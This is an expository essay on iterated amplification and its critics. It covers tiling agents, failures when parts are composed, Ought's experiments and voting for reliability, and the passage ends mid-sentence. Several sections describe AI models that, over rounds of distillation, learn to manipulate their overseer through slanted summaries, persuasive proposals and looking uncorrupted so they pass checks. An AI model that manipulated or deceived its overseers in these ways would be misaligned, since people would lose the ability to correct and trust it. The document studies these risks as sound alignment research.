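When a reader asked what the last outcome would look like, Armstrong described a goal that would be safe to pursue once people had solved certain specific problems. Developers would build a few levels of higher intelligence to solve them, with physical or motivational constraints to stop things going wrong in the meantime. This is close to the limited plan he had already welcomed, which stops at about A[10]. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* also suggests that progress on working out what people value might open up methods that don't work today, perhaps including an altered version of amplification.

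The best reply to the list came from a reader who accepted it for systems in which every model maximises some simple measure of value. In those systems, either the measure is already right and the induction is unnecessary, or it is wrong and bad things happen. But the early models need not maximise anything simple. A model could want to help people, know that it doesn't know how best to do so, and therefore ask for feedback and defer to them. After many rounds it might learn what people want well enough to pursue it directly. Until then it would be corrigible, and the induction would have mattered.

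The sum suggests why this is at least possible. The bound 2 − 1/n shows that S(n) stays below 2, and we can prove it without knowing that S(n) approaches π²/6, about 1.645. In the same way, an invariant could leave out most of what people value and still rule out disaster. Christiano hoped for something like this, a model that never fails in a way people can't recover from, even in the laboratory. Such a model could leave a very wide margin around anything that might be irreversibly destructive, so it wouldn't need an exact idea of what people want.

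A reader objected that the margin disappears once the AI does something important. If people use it to help prevent a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is no longer separate from the task. A mistake anywhere in its reasoning could be dangerous, and many small decisions can go wrong together for the same reason. So the reply shows a gap in Armstrong's list but doesn't show that any particular property fills it. Corrigibility is the leading candidate, but whether a model can learn and keep it is disputed separately.

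### Whether the recursion does any work

Suppose someone does find a property that survives every round. Several critics have asked why that person would still need the rounds.

The last of Armstrong's four criticisms, which he called the weakest, is that the scheme depends on solutions to many other problems. For example, people would need to turn H's contradictory preferences into a single goal and keep that goal stable when the AI's picture of the world changes. He argued that if they had those solutions, they could program a friendly AI outright.

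Eric Langlois gave a more precise version in his comment under *Prize for probable problems*. He argued that if the final model is aligned with H, it and every model before it must contain H's values at least implicitly, so distillation must preserve those values. Anyone who could prove that distillation preserves H's values could plausibly use a similar method to extract them from H directly, and then train a powerful agent to act on them.

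Langlois also doubted that H would be easier to instruct than a machine. Amplification can easily become a search in which H repeatedly asks what an action would lead to and how good that result would be. This search fails wherever H misjudges a result. To prevent this, H would need precise rules, and Langlois thought writing them would be as hard as writing safe rules for an ordinary computer.

One reply was that A[1] only has to learn corrigibility, not H's values, and that a later model could learn the values. Langlois answered that his argument also works with "corrigibility" in place of "values". A more direct reply was that developers could skip amplification if they could train an aligned model without a more powerful aligned system to start from. Langlois had assumed that they could train one this way.

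Yudkowsky made the objection more general. He wrote that people can build an aeroplane only if they understand aerodynamics well enough. Working out how to build birds, combining them into a platform that carries more than one bird can, and then combining the platforms wouldn't replace that understanding. He also argued that a government wouldn't be made honest by having voters choose representatives slightly wiser than themselves, who then chose others slightly wiser again. He applied the same reasoning to inspecting small steps of thought, arguing that anyone who could tell which local properties of those steps add up to safe intelligence would have solved the alignment problem and could build the safe system directly.

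The sum shows that this kind of redundancy does occur. The inductive step worked because 1/(n+1)² is less than 1/n − 1/(n+1). Applied to every term after the first, the same inequality gives

S(n) ≤ 1 + (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + … + (1/(n−1) − 1/n) = 2 − 1/n

with no need to go from one case to the next. All the insight was in the inequality.

Christiano largely accepted this. He agreed that any safe way to amplify could probably also produce a safe AI without the rounds, and called this a great reason to expect amplification to be hard. But without the rounds, the AI would need a huge amount of computation. With five questions per person, a full tree of depth 20 would take some 3.4 billion years of one person's thought. A proof takes about as much work with induction as without it, but a correct method of computing can take far too long to run. Christiano compared this with AlphaGo Zero,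 which also relies on a procedure that would play perfect Go with unlimited computing power. Knowing that procedure isn't enough to produce a strong player, so the program still had to improve in rounds.

The comparison answers the aeroplane example better than it answers Yudkowsky's worry about where the guarantee comes from. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he imagined a neural network whose Go moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state the original reaches after 100 steps, runs it for another 200, trains again on the result, and expects the play to keep improving. If the original would eventually stop improving, so will its successors, and there is no external measure of whether their play is getting better or worse. A round of training can therefore only speed up a process that would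 already reach good answers, given enough time.

Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected that people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even working in short sessions.

Christiano also objected to the assumption that making AI more powerful always requires new alignment work. His example was cryptography. Programmers need time to get an encryption library working and to fix what breaks when they first scale it up. After that, if an eavesdropper gets a faster computer, users can run the same program with a longer key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys the eavesdropper has to try and adds very little work for the sender. Many other algorithms also keep working as their inputs grow. Christiano hoped alignment would be similar, with a method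 that developers could test on scaled-down systems and then reuse.

Cryptographers have an advantage here because they can state exactly what an eavesdropper must not be able to do. But their confidence still depends on assumptions about the eavesdropper. An eavesdropper with a large quantum computer could break RSA, a widely used cipher, even if its keys were somewhat longer.

Christiano put the chance that alignment is among the tasks that scale well at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky was more than 90 per cent confident that it isn't. He gave significant weight to the possibility that every advance in AI would need its own improvised safety work, so he was also interested in institutions that could make such work possible. He guessed that about half of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about the difficulty of safe amplification, and the rest was about whether the usual method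 of training neural networks can ever give a worst-case guarantee.

### Agents that trust their own proofs

In a 2013 draft for MIRI, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalized a related problem, in which an agent that acts only on proofs wants to build a successor like itself. They called such agents tiling agents because the same design repeats across generations, like tiles across a floor.

Suppose the agent reasons in a formal system T, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and takes an action b only if T proves Safe(b). Its successor will follow the same rule with the same T. To approve the successor without checking each of its future actions, the agent needs T to prove, for every b,

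if T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b).

The agent can affirm the reliability of its own proofs only for actions that T already proves safe. This follows from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 and which states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. If the agent could affirm its reliability for every statement, T would prove every statement, including false ones.

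The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P", and add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system proves that T doesn't prove P, and therefore that T together with "P is false" is consistent. The enlarged system has then proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. Assuming that P is false therefore leads to a contradiction, so T proves P.

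Because of the Löbian obstacle, an agent that reasons in a formal system T can approve a successor only if the successor uses a weaker system that T proves sound. That successor can in turn approve only a successor with an even weaker system, so the systems get weaker with each generation.

The obstacle is specific to delegation. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent must affirm in advance every judgement its successor might make, which is much more than endorsing one action. The same difficulty arises for a machine that rewrites its own code, and one way to reduce it is to restrict which parts the machine may change. Some ways around the obstacle exist. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) extended an earlier proof that certain agents can approve similar successors in environments where they can prove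 some basic favourable properties.

The problem also affects common models of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics become inconsistent once they include statements that refer to themselves. These logics assume that a person who knows something also knows that they know it, and draws every conclusion that follows. The paper proposes two alternatives that avoid the inconsistency.

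Christiano's scheme doesn't run into the obstacle in this form, because the team judges its student by tests and fallible reasoning and never has to prove that the student is always right. In both cases, though, the judge is stronger than what it approves. Amplification is supposed to restore the lost strength before the next approval, but nothing in the chain of proofs does. In his replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano doubted that work on tiling agents would make his main difficulties qualitatively easier. He expected it to help at least a little, but thought that working on those difficulties directly was far more promising.

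Later work has moved away from proofs. Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) built on this in *Understanding Trust*, using agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. In their terms, a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. They warn that a desirable property rarely tiles alone, because an argument that it persists will rely on other features of the agent that must also persist. The invariant must again be strengthened to include everything that the inductive step uses.

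Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in one decision. If results depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks, then for every plan that involves rewriting itself, an equally good plan produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no real agent can settle everything in advance. They want an agent that can trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict.

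An agent that makes one choice at a time comes closer, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and wipes its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too. It has a reason to rewrite itself, because it would get more by pressing green both times.

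Demski and colleagues need five assumptions to exclude such cases. One is that each change to the agent alters its response to only one situation. Another is that the agent can estimate the value of its best future choice without knowing which choice that will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They present the results as sketches and think much more work is needed before significant practical advice can be drawn from tiling theorems.

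The theorems concern stability, and they hold whatever the agent values. A version of Armstrong's robot that met the assumptions would also have no reason to rewrite itself, and would keep wanting all six boxes in the hole. Demski and colleagues expect that the limits on self-modification can be loosened considerably but not removed. An agent that learns from experience cannot find out whether a permanent change to itself was good, because some of the consequences are always still to come.

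## Well-behaved parts and the behaviour of the whole

To last through every round, a property must survive amplification. In comments MIRI published in 2018, Yudkowsky disputed that a team of well-behaved copies must itself behave well. He argued that good intentions may not add up the way effort does, so the team might behave badly even if no member was hostile and training had not gone wrong.

### Members who don't understand the whole

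Yudkowsky started from the idea that an agent's good intentions can guide only what the agent understands. In a large enough team, no member understands what the whole team is doing, so the members' intentions have no obvious way to guide it. The team could then do something that every member would have refused to do.

To illustrate this, Yudkowsky reversed the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. In Searle's version, a person who knows only English sits in a room and answers messages in Chinese by following a huge set of written rules for handling the symbols. The answers are fluent, but the person doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough to produce understanding. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't. If so, the person's wishes don't affect the room's decisions. When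 the room orders a meal in Chinese, the person inside can't choose the dish, because they don't know that the symbols are an order.

Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to describe what the team would look like before it was distilled into one model. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano described people who live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, without any of them knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

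He thinks giving the members more freedom wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose that good and moral people operate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. With suitable rules, it can run any program, including a dangerous one. Even if the operators were allowed to break the rules for reasons of conscience, someone who sees only one symbol couldn't tell whether the calculation served a good purpose. Similarly, the scanner missed a password once OpenAI's model had split it in two.

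Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that such a team couldn't manage. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope, without writing out the enormous table of second derivatives known as the Hessian. The workers in his example start the day knowing only arithmetic, are clever enough to reach algebra by evening, and then stop for good.

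Yudkowsky wanted a task that everyday comparisons couldn't explain. Workers can get some idea of a second derivative by thinking of acceleration. But he doubted that any comparison would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design, or that such a person would ever think of such a comparison. The workers could write textbooks for their successors, but each new worker has only a day to read, so no one would ever acquire an understanding that takes longer than a day to build. If the team produced the method anyway, he thought, its members would have contributed about as much understanding as an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

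The team in the example may not be capable enough to make the invention. If it is, its capability may come from a process that no member understands, in which case the members' goodness gives no assurance about what the process is for.

Yudkowsky worried less about a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos, who would have time to learn what they were working on. He thought it could do good things, although it might still go wrong as a civilisation. But as he understood the scheme, developers would need a great many examples of each member's work, too many to collect if each took a month. He also understood that the first members would be less able than Christiano, perhaps less able than an average person. He wasn't sure that such people, with a day each, would ever invent the wheel.

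This argument applies more directly to the full tree of people than to a team of distilled models. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that training keeps the answers and discards the way the team split the question. The trained model may work completely differently, using rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. A[20] might therefore understand calculus well, even if no one-day worker could. The trained models on the team would then have some understanding of the whole, but H, whose good character was the starting point of the scheme, might not follow the mathematics. Relying on A[20]'s good intentions then means assuming that the previous twenty rounds preserved them.

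The argument also doesn't show that the team will do harm. A thousand clerks can add up a town's accounts, one page each, without anyone reading all the pages. The total is right because someone understood why adding the page totals gives the overall total. No one needs to grasp every detail of the whole as long as someone understands how the parts fit together. Yudkowsky was asking Christiano for something similar, a true assumption that was narrower than "any system of aligned parts is aligned" and that the team's safety could rest on. He said he didn't know which assumption Christiano had in mind.

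### Adding ability without adding a harmful aim

Christiano answered that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, not merely from well-meaning agents working together. Optimisation here means choosing among many possibilities by how well they score on some measure. It becomes harmful when the measure differs from what people want and the search is strong enough to exploit the difference. His aim was to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them into more capable ones without introducing any, and repeat the process.

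Amplification then has to ensure that the way the members work together doesn't create a search for something H doesn't want, rather than that their good intentions spread to the whole. The Turing machine example shows that good people can run a dangerous program, but someone has to write that program, or some process has to find it. If the members only break questions into sensible parts and combine the answers carefully, it is much less obvious where a dangerous program would come from.

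A critic later objected that even employees pursue their own interests at their employer's expense. Christiano replied that employees bring a lot of pressure towards misalignment, from their evolutionary history and from everything they think about. He said his goal was to build a team without that pressure, and that he wasn't claiming to have achieved it.

He granted Yudkowsky's central point that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, which would leave the scheme with the problem it was meant to solve. Yudkowsky thought this was likely, because the easiest way for limited workers to produce brilliant results is to run a powerful search. They could generate designs at random, keep the ones they rate highest, vary those and repeat. If that search became much smarter than the workers, Yudkowsky expected it to find ways to get them to write down high ratings, because people are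 not secure systems.

They therefore agreed that the team must not get its ability from such a search, but disagreed about whether anything else would make the team capable enough. Christiano described this as a disagreement about whether people can break up cognitive work, and hoped to settle it by experiment.

### How a team can select for the wrong thing

A harmful search can arise without anyone choosing it. In the example Eric Langlois described under *Prize for probable problems*, the search comes from asking two ordinary questions, what an action would lead to and how good that result would be. It fails wherever H misjudges a result.

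A longer search makes this worse. Suppose one bridge design in a thousand has a hidden fault that makes it look better to H than any sound design. If the copies propose ten designs, the chance that at least one is faulty is about 1 per cent. If they propose 5,000, the chance is more than 99 per cent, and H will almost certainly choose a faulty one. This can happen even if the copy that proposes designs, the copy that predicts results and H all do their jobs honestly.

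#### Summaries that decide the question

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong compared H to a king with all-seeing ministers. By the later rounds, the problems are far too large for H to examine directly, so copies have to summarise the facts and predict what each policy would do. The way they phrase the summaries could lead H to almost any decision.

They could do this without lying. A summary of the bridge project could begin with the forty jobs it would create or the twelve families who would lose their homes. Both facts may be true, and H may decide differently depending on which comes first. Armstrong concluded that a rule against false statements isn't enough, and that nobody has a clear definition of an informative summary.

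The copies wouldn't have to conspire either, because a shared leaning and the ability to influence H would be enough. Copies of one model are likely to share leanings, so asking ten of them gives H much less protection than asking ten advisers with different backgrounds, whose biases might partly cancel out.

Armstrong suspected that perfectly neutral advice might be impossible, because every way of presenting a choice affects what H prefers. People's values also conflict and have gaps. H would settle the conflicts one decision at a time, in whatever way the summaries made seem natural. An H who cares about friendship but doesn't think to mention it at the crucial moment might approve a plan that leaves it out.

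H could ask another copy to argue the opposite case, or to list what the first summary omitted. That should expose a careless summary, provided the second copy notices the omission and can explain it briefly enough for H to follow. Both conditions mattered in Ought's experiments.

#### Imitating only what the overseer accepts

Armstrong also described how a manipulative model could develop over several rounds from a team that had none at the start. H asks several copies for a plan, each with a different random starting point, and stops them as soon as one offers a plan that H likes. Distillation then trains the next model to produce plans like the accepted one. Each round therefore favours plans that win H's approval quickly, and after a few rounds the models might be extremely good at manipulating H. By then, H's tools for noticing the problem would come from the same models.

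An invented example shows how fast this could happen. Suppose 1 per cent of proposals are manipulative, perhaps only because an appealing story happens to obscure a serious drawback. H accepts 90 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the honest ones, which describe their drawbacks plainly. The next model learns only from the accepted proposals and produces both kinds in exactly the same proportions.

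Out of 1,000 proposals, 10 are manipulative and 990 are honest. H accepts 9 of the first kind and 99 of the second, so 9 out of 108 accepted proposals are manipulative, or about 8 per cent. If the acceptance rates stay the same, the shares develop like this:

| Rounds completed | Manipulative to honest proposals | Manipulative share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 : 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 : 99 | 45% |
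| 3 | 729 : 99 | 88% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of manipulative to honest proposals by the same number:

new ratio = old ratio × (acceptance rate for manipulative proposals ÷ acceptance rate for honest proposals).

Here that number is 90 ÷ 10 = 9. A much weaker preference would have the same effect more slowly. If H accepted 11 per cent of manipulative proposals and 10 per cent of honest ones, manipulative proposals would pass half the total in round 49. By the same formula, the manipulative share would fall if H accepted honest proposals more often than manipulative ones. So the outcome depends on whether manipulation is even slightly more likely than honest advice to persuade H, with all the help available.

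The example simplifies the process. In practice only some of the training data would come from choices between competing proposals, which would slow the change. But the manipulative proposals might become more persuasive from round to round, which would speed it up.

H could check for manipulation, but Armstrong answered that this selects for models that look uncorrupted. Some of these will be uncorrupted, but it may be easier for a corrupted model than for an honest one to seem "more saintly than the saints". In the example, suppose that H's check catches 99 per cent of the manipulative proposals at the start and never improves. In the first round, the manipulative share falls to about a tenth of what it was. But one proposal in 10,000 is manipulative in a way that the check can't detect, and H still accepts 90 per cent of that kind. These proposals make up about 40 per cent of the total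 after four rounds and 86 per cent after five, so the check delays the outcome by two rounds.

A check that improved in every round could do much better, and Christiano's plan to have the team constantly search for faults in the current model is meant to provide one. The result would then depend on whether the team improved at detecting faults faster than the models improved at evading detection. We can't predict that from the numbers in the example.

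John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described the same kind of selection in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, selects for the problems that people systematically overlook, even in a model with little ability. People then see fewer of the model's failures, which makes it harder to learn from them. The argument is also relevant to distillation by rewards, except that there a team gives the ratings instead of an unaided person.

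#### Pressure from the overseer

H could also start the manipulation. Armstrong imagines being the overseer at a middle level, where he trusts his own decisions but doesn't trust whoever will oversee the more powerful models later. So he asks his copies for phrases that will persuade the later overseers, and for advice on which tasks to delay and which to rush. He can test the phrases on himself. Distillation then produces a model skilled at manipulating overseers.

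The H in this story isn't selfish, and may sincerely believe this is the right thing to do. Someone might have the same motive if the copies' findings threatened their political or religious views. Keeping the same person as H throughout would remove some reasons for distrust, but not all, since H might fear what the later models will persuade H to believe.

Armstrong thought that people could easily patch each of these examples, but worried that they could not know when they had found every such problem. He wanted a principled reason to expect that no serious holes remained, and was fairly hopeful that Christiano or someone else would find such a reason. He worried much more about how anyone would work out what people really prefer.

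Christiano himself named similar dangers in a later exchange. People might deliberately use powerful optimisation to keep up with competitors and then fail to align it. Ideas could compete to spread from person to person through the tree. A person in the tree might sometimes start pursuing a harmful goal, at random or because of an unusual situation. He said he was struggling with these problems and believed there were plausible ways to deal with them. His critic replied that he had never seriously tried.

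### Experiments on splitting tasks

When Yudkowsky proposed his test case, Christiano first replied that they could run the experiment. Developing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning in 2018, so they couldn't use the invention of Hessian-free optimisation itself as the task. Christiano wanted simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would make different predictions, but said he didn't know Yudkowsky's view well enough to choose them. The experiments that people did run mostly tested whether a team could do the work at all. Their results bear on Yudkowsky's first doubt, about ability, and only indirectly on his second, about what that ability would be used for.

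#### Programs that already know how to split

Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five kinds of puzzle, including the shortest-path problem described earlier. In another, the model sees a list of up to 64 items, each of which points to one item on the list, and has to work out where a given number of jumps would lead. To find the result of 50 jumps, the team asks where 25 jumps lead and then where another 25 lead from there. A copy can answer the question about 25 jumps without being told that the original question was about 50.

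A hand-written program played H and split the puzzles. A second network learned to imitate this program, so the researchers needed to consult the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle. Ordinary training on correct answers used tens of millions of examples. Learning to split a problem can therefore take far fewer demonstrations than learning to solve it, although amplification needed about twice as much computation per question.

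Christiano and colleagues say that the results give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real problems, but they offer three arguments that they can. First, the team of copies doesn't have to be efficient, because the next model can still learn from ten copies that do only 10 per cent better than one. Second, the copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to split into parts that they can do at the same time. Third, each copy learns only to solve the problem in front of it, so the team avoids the office politics of a human organisation.

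Their realistic example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. Copies compare how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong, and H decides how much each consideration should count. A team working this way could plausibly make better recommendations than one copy. But the 10 per cent argument concerns only ability, and a team that became 10 per cent better at winning H's approval would also give the next model something to learn.

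#### Ought's trials with people

In its early trials, Ought (2018) tested splitting with human volunteers over seven one-hour sessions, using an application called Mosaic that let people break questions into smaller ones. Each session had seven to ten participants from organisations such as OpenAI and MIRI. In six of the sessions, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American university entrance test. The sessions took about 50 hours of people's time in total, including time spent discussing strategy. Ought called the trials exploratory and said they were not meant to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. Its goal for the first half of 2019 was to reach the point where it could gather such evidence (Ought, 2019).

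In a related trial in the autumn of 2018, volunteers worked on programming problems in relay. Each had ten minutes to read the notes and code so far, add something and hand over to the next person. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. Many problems had only a few contributors, and nobody had much practice, so the results can't be fairly compared with working alone.

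In the relay, one chain of 41 people made substantial progress on a problem but never solved it, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code. Ten minutes wasn't long enough to understand such a large program and find the mistake. Everyone in the chain wanted the right answer, but they kept passing on the same error.

Ought then switched from asking people to split up a task to asking them to split up the job of judging an expert's argument. This is closer to H's job in the later rounds, when H has to assess work too large to read.

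In the resulting experiment, Ought (2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step. Some judged whether the quotations supported a smaller claim, while others assumed the smaller claims were true and judged whether they supported the main one. The group accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

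Ought analysed 49 claims, of which 24 were true and 25 false, and collected 2,722 judgements. Without an argument to read, people did no better than chance. With the longest arguments, the group accepted 10 of the true claims and only one of the false ones, so it judged 34 of the 49 correctly, or 69 per cent. Calling every claim false would have scored 51 per cent.

That result depends heavily on how Ought combined the judges' estimates. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so Ought had to decide how much weight to give the most sceptical ones and how confident the group had to be. It chose the values behind the 69 per cent after seeing the data. Two other reasonable choices gave 59 and 55 per cent. Shorter arguments reached 65 per cent, and Ought could not tell whether the longer ones were better. Ought described the method as brittle in its current form, even for arguments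 of only a few steps.

The mistakes are more informative about composition than the overall score is. With one of the other settings, the group accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases the judges overlooked that part of the claim had no support. One such claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims described the film's politics, its controversial reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Together they seemed to support the main claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and so could not point out that the evidence was missing.

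In another case, the claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations included the words "kids" and "brats", which in the full review clearly meant immature adults. The information that would have corrected the mistake was scattered across the review, so the critic couldn't fit it into one short extract. The evidence looked reasonable to a judge who saw only one step, though a judge could have seen the problem by reading the whole review.

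These cases come close to Armstrong's worry about summaries. A writer argues for a false conclusion, honest judges examine the pieces, and the conclusion passes. Ought thought it would help to let critics give explanations as well as quotations, and to use simpler steps in larger trees, but it had not yet tried these changes. The experiment also produced some evidence in favour of splitting, since judges who each saw one fragment did better than chance at recognising a false conclusion, and with strict settings they very rarely accepted one.

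#### Summaries of whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), by researchers at OpenAI, applied splitting to a realistic task and combined it with training. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised short sections of a novel, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could rate the model's work without reading the book, because at each level they compared a summary only with the text it was based on.

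The model produced sensible summaries of whole novels, and for about 5 per cent of the books they were as good as summaries written by people. This was early evidence that people can train a model on work too long for them to check in one piece. But checking one step at a time has limits. If a summary of chapter three leaves out a remark that explains the ending, a person who checks only the next level up cannot notice the omission. Every later step may be accurate relative to the text below it, and the final summary will still lack something essential to the story.

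### Whether organisations are evidence

In another critique from 2022, Wentworth argued that ordinary work experience gives people good reason to doubt factored cognition. He thought anyone who has worked in a company with more than a dozen employees has seen how badly people split up problems. Some of his readers thought companies showed the opposite, because large ones divide work among many people and so achieve things that no individual could. Christiano and colleagues had also cited human organisations in support of their main assumption.

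Wentworth replied that a hundred people usually get more done than one because they put in a hundred times as much work. Factored cognition depends on the stronger claim that they can solve the problem even if nobody does a large part of it. He agreed that some problems split well, and named assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. But a plan that relies on splitting has to split every part of the alignment problem, and then every part of those parts. A single piece that people can't divide without losing something essential could ruin the result.

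Wei Dai, although sceptical of HCH for other reasons, questioned whether offices and firms are a good comparison. Their members have different interests, and economists' main explanations of why organisations waste effort depend on those differences. The people in HCH are copies who want the same thing, and there is no limit to how many of them can work without pay. Wentworth answered that shared goals don't remove the problem of information, because someone still has to work out which piece of work matters and whose mistake caused a failure.

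A participant in the discussion supported him with an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that each person could do as they liked and would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took. Even though they already trusted each other to report honestly, the price saved them a great deal of negotiation. They had agreed about what they wanted all along, but they hadn't known how much risk each activity posed to the others. Dai didn't think this settled the matter, because detailed, laborious work is a smaller problem for a tree with unlimited free labour.

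Wentworth also thought that a tree of well-meaning people could develop a harmful selection process. Someone far down the tree might ignore the assigned question and return an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is convincing, the person one level up passes it on, whether or not it is true. The tree behind ten rounds of the bridge example contains more than twelve million quarter-hours of work, so a message that occurs to one person in a million would arise about twelve times. The messages that reach the top are the ones that people find hardest not to pass on. The persuasive message that Christiano had mentioned as a danger in HCH could therefore arise without anyone designing it.

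One reader asked whether regular experiments would prevent this, since a false message should fail a test. Wentworth had already doubted that they would, because even people with good intentions tend to avoid tests that might prove them wrong, and a message would spread further if its supporters avoided them. None of the trials with people was large enough to settle the question. The longest arguments in Ought's film-review experiment had about four steps, far too few for messages to compete in this way.

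## Small error rates and rare harmful inputs

A team can be less dependable than its members even when no member manipulates anyone. If H needs ten answers and one is wrong, the recommendation may be wrong too. A misleading argument that fools one copy of the model will probably fool the others. Christiano treated occasional errors and misleading inputs as separate problems because they need different remedies. Asking more copies helps against random failures, but not against an input that makes every copy fail.

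### Voting among copies

Suppose A[n] fails on 1 per cent of questions, a task takes ten calls to it, and a single failed call ruins the task. All ten calls succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so the team fails 9.6 per cent of the time, almost ten times as often as A[n], even though it may be far more capable.

Christiano proposed reliability amplification in October 2016 to reverse this loss. Engineers use the same basic idea to protect a computation from faulty parts: they run it three times and go with the majority. If each team fails with probability f and the failures are independent, at least two of three teams fail with probability

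3f²(1 − f) + f³.

For f = 0.096, the majority of three teams is wrong about 2.6 per cent of the time. That is much less often than one team, but a single copy failed on only 1 per cent of questions, so the round has still made the system less reliable. With five teams, at least three have to fail before the majority is wrong, which happens about 0.75 per cent of the time, so the system is now more reliable than A[n] was.

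Voting works only if the failures are independent. Suppose a fifth of the failures are common to all copies, perhaps because every copy learned the same wrong price for steel. All the teams then fail together 1.9 per cent of the time, however many vote.

| Arrangement | Calls | Failure rate, all failures independent | Failure rate, a fifth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
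| Vote among three teams | 30 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Vote among five teams | 50 | 0.75% | 2.3% |
| Vote among three copies on every call | 30 | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Vote among a very large number of teams | – | almost 0 | 1.9% |

The fourth row uses the same thirty calls as the second but votes earlier, so the team can outvote a wrong answer before it spoils the other nine. If failures are independent, this makes the system almost nine times more reliable. The gain is much smaller when failures are shared, because three copies with the same false belief will give the same wrong answer at every stage. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, voting reduces variance but not bias.

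The number of voters matters even more over several rounds. With three teams voting at the end of each round and every failure independent, a failure rate of 1 per cent rises to 2.6 per cent, then 13 per cent, then 86 per cent. A rate of 0.1 per cent falls to 0.03 per cent and then to 0.003 per cent. The threshold is about 0.35 per cent. Below it, voting removes more failures than the extra calls add, and the advantage grows with each round. Christiano argued more generally that if a round multiplies a small failure rate by a constant and voting roughly squares it, the combination improves reliability whenever the starting rate is low enough.

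Distillation by rewards already provides some of this protection. If one rating in a hundred is nonsense, the average reward for an action shifts by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model that learns from average rewards should still avoid actions whose sensible ratings are very low. A model that copies the team's answers doesn't average them, so it can learn to reproduce the one answer in a hundred that is harmful.

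### When good answers differ

The arithmetic above assumes that all copies that get the question right give the same answer. Two good recommendations about the bridge will almost never have the same wording, and they may favour different designs. Christiano gives an extreme case with 99 good answers and one bad one, in which each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1 per cent.

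He also assumes that a failing copy may be working against the others, which is worse than an honest mistake. In his proposal, three copies discuss the question and each suggests an action. Each then votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the team picks at random among the suggestions with the most votes. With a 1 per cent failure rate, two or more copies are bad in only about 0.03 per cent of cases, but exactly one is bad in about 3 per cent. If the good copies can't tell good suggestions from bad ones, the bad copy's suggestion wins in a third of those cases, which brings the failure rate back to about 1 per cent. The gain from voting therefore depends on how much better than chance the two good copies are at recognising a good suggestion.

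A critic who entered Christiano's contest argued, in the discussion under *Prize for probable problems*, that voting among copies misses the most dangerous errors. Aligned copies can vote only against errors they notice, so an error too subtle for any of them to notice passes the vote. The next model then learns the error, and thousands of new copies have it too.

Plans that take several steps are harder still. Suppose three copies each have a scheme for buying the land, and the team votes for the first step of one of them. Only the copy that suggested it knows what comes next, so if that copy later fails, the others can't carry on. Christiano replied that the copies would have to write a shared plan that any of them could continue. He thought his method also needs copies of roughly equal ability, because a much cleverer bad copy could tip the choice between two good suggestions towards whichever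 one will fail in a way the others can't foresee.

All this discussion leaves each copy less time for the question itself, so reliability amplification lowers capability. Suppose that splitting tasks adds an amount a to the team's capability and multiplies its failure rate by r, and that one stage of voting costs an amount b of capability and divides the failure rate by s. Repeating both steps in the right proportion makes the system more capable without making it less reliable if

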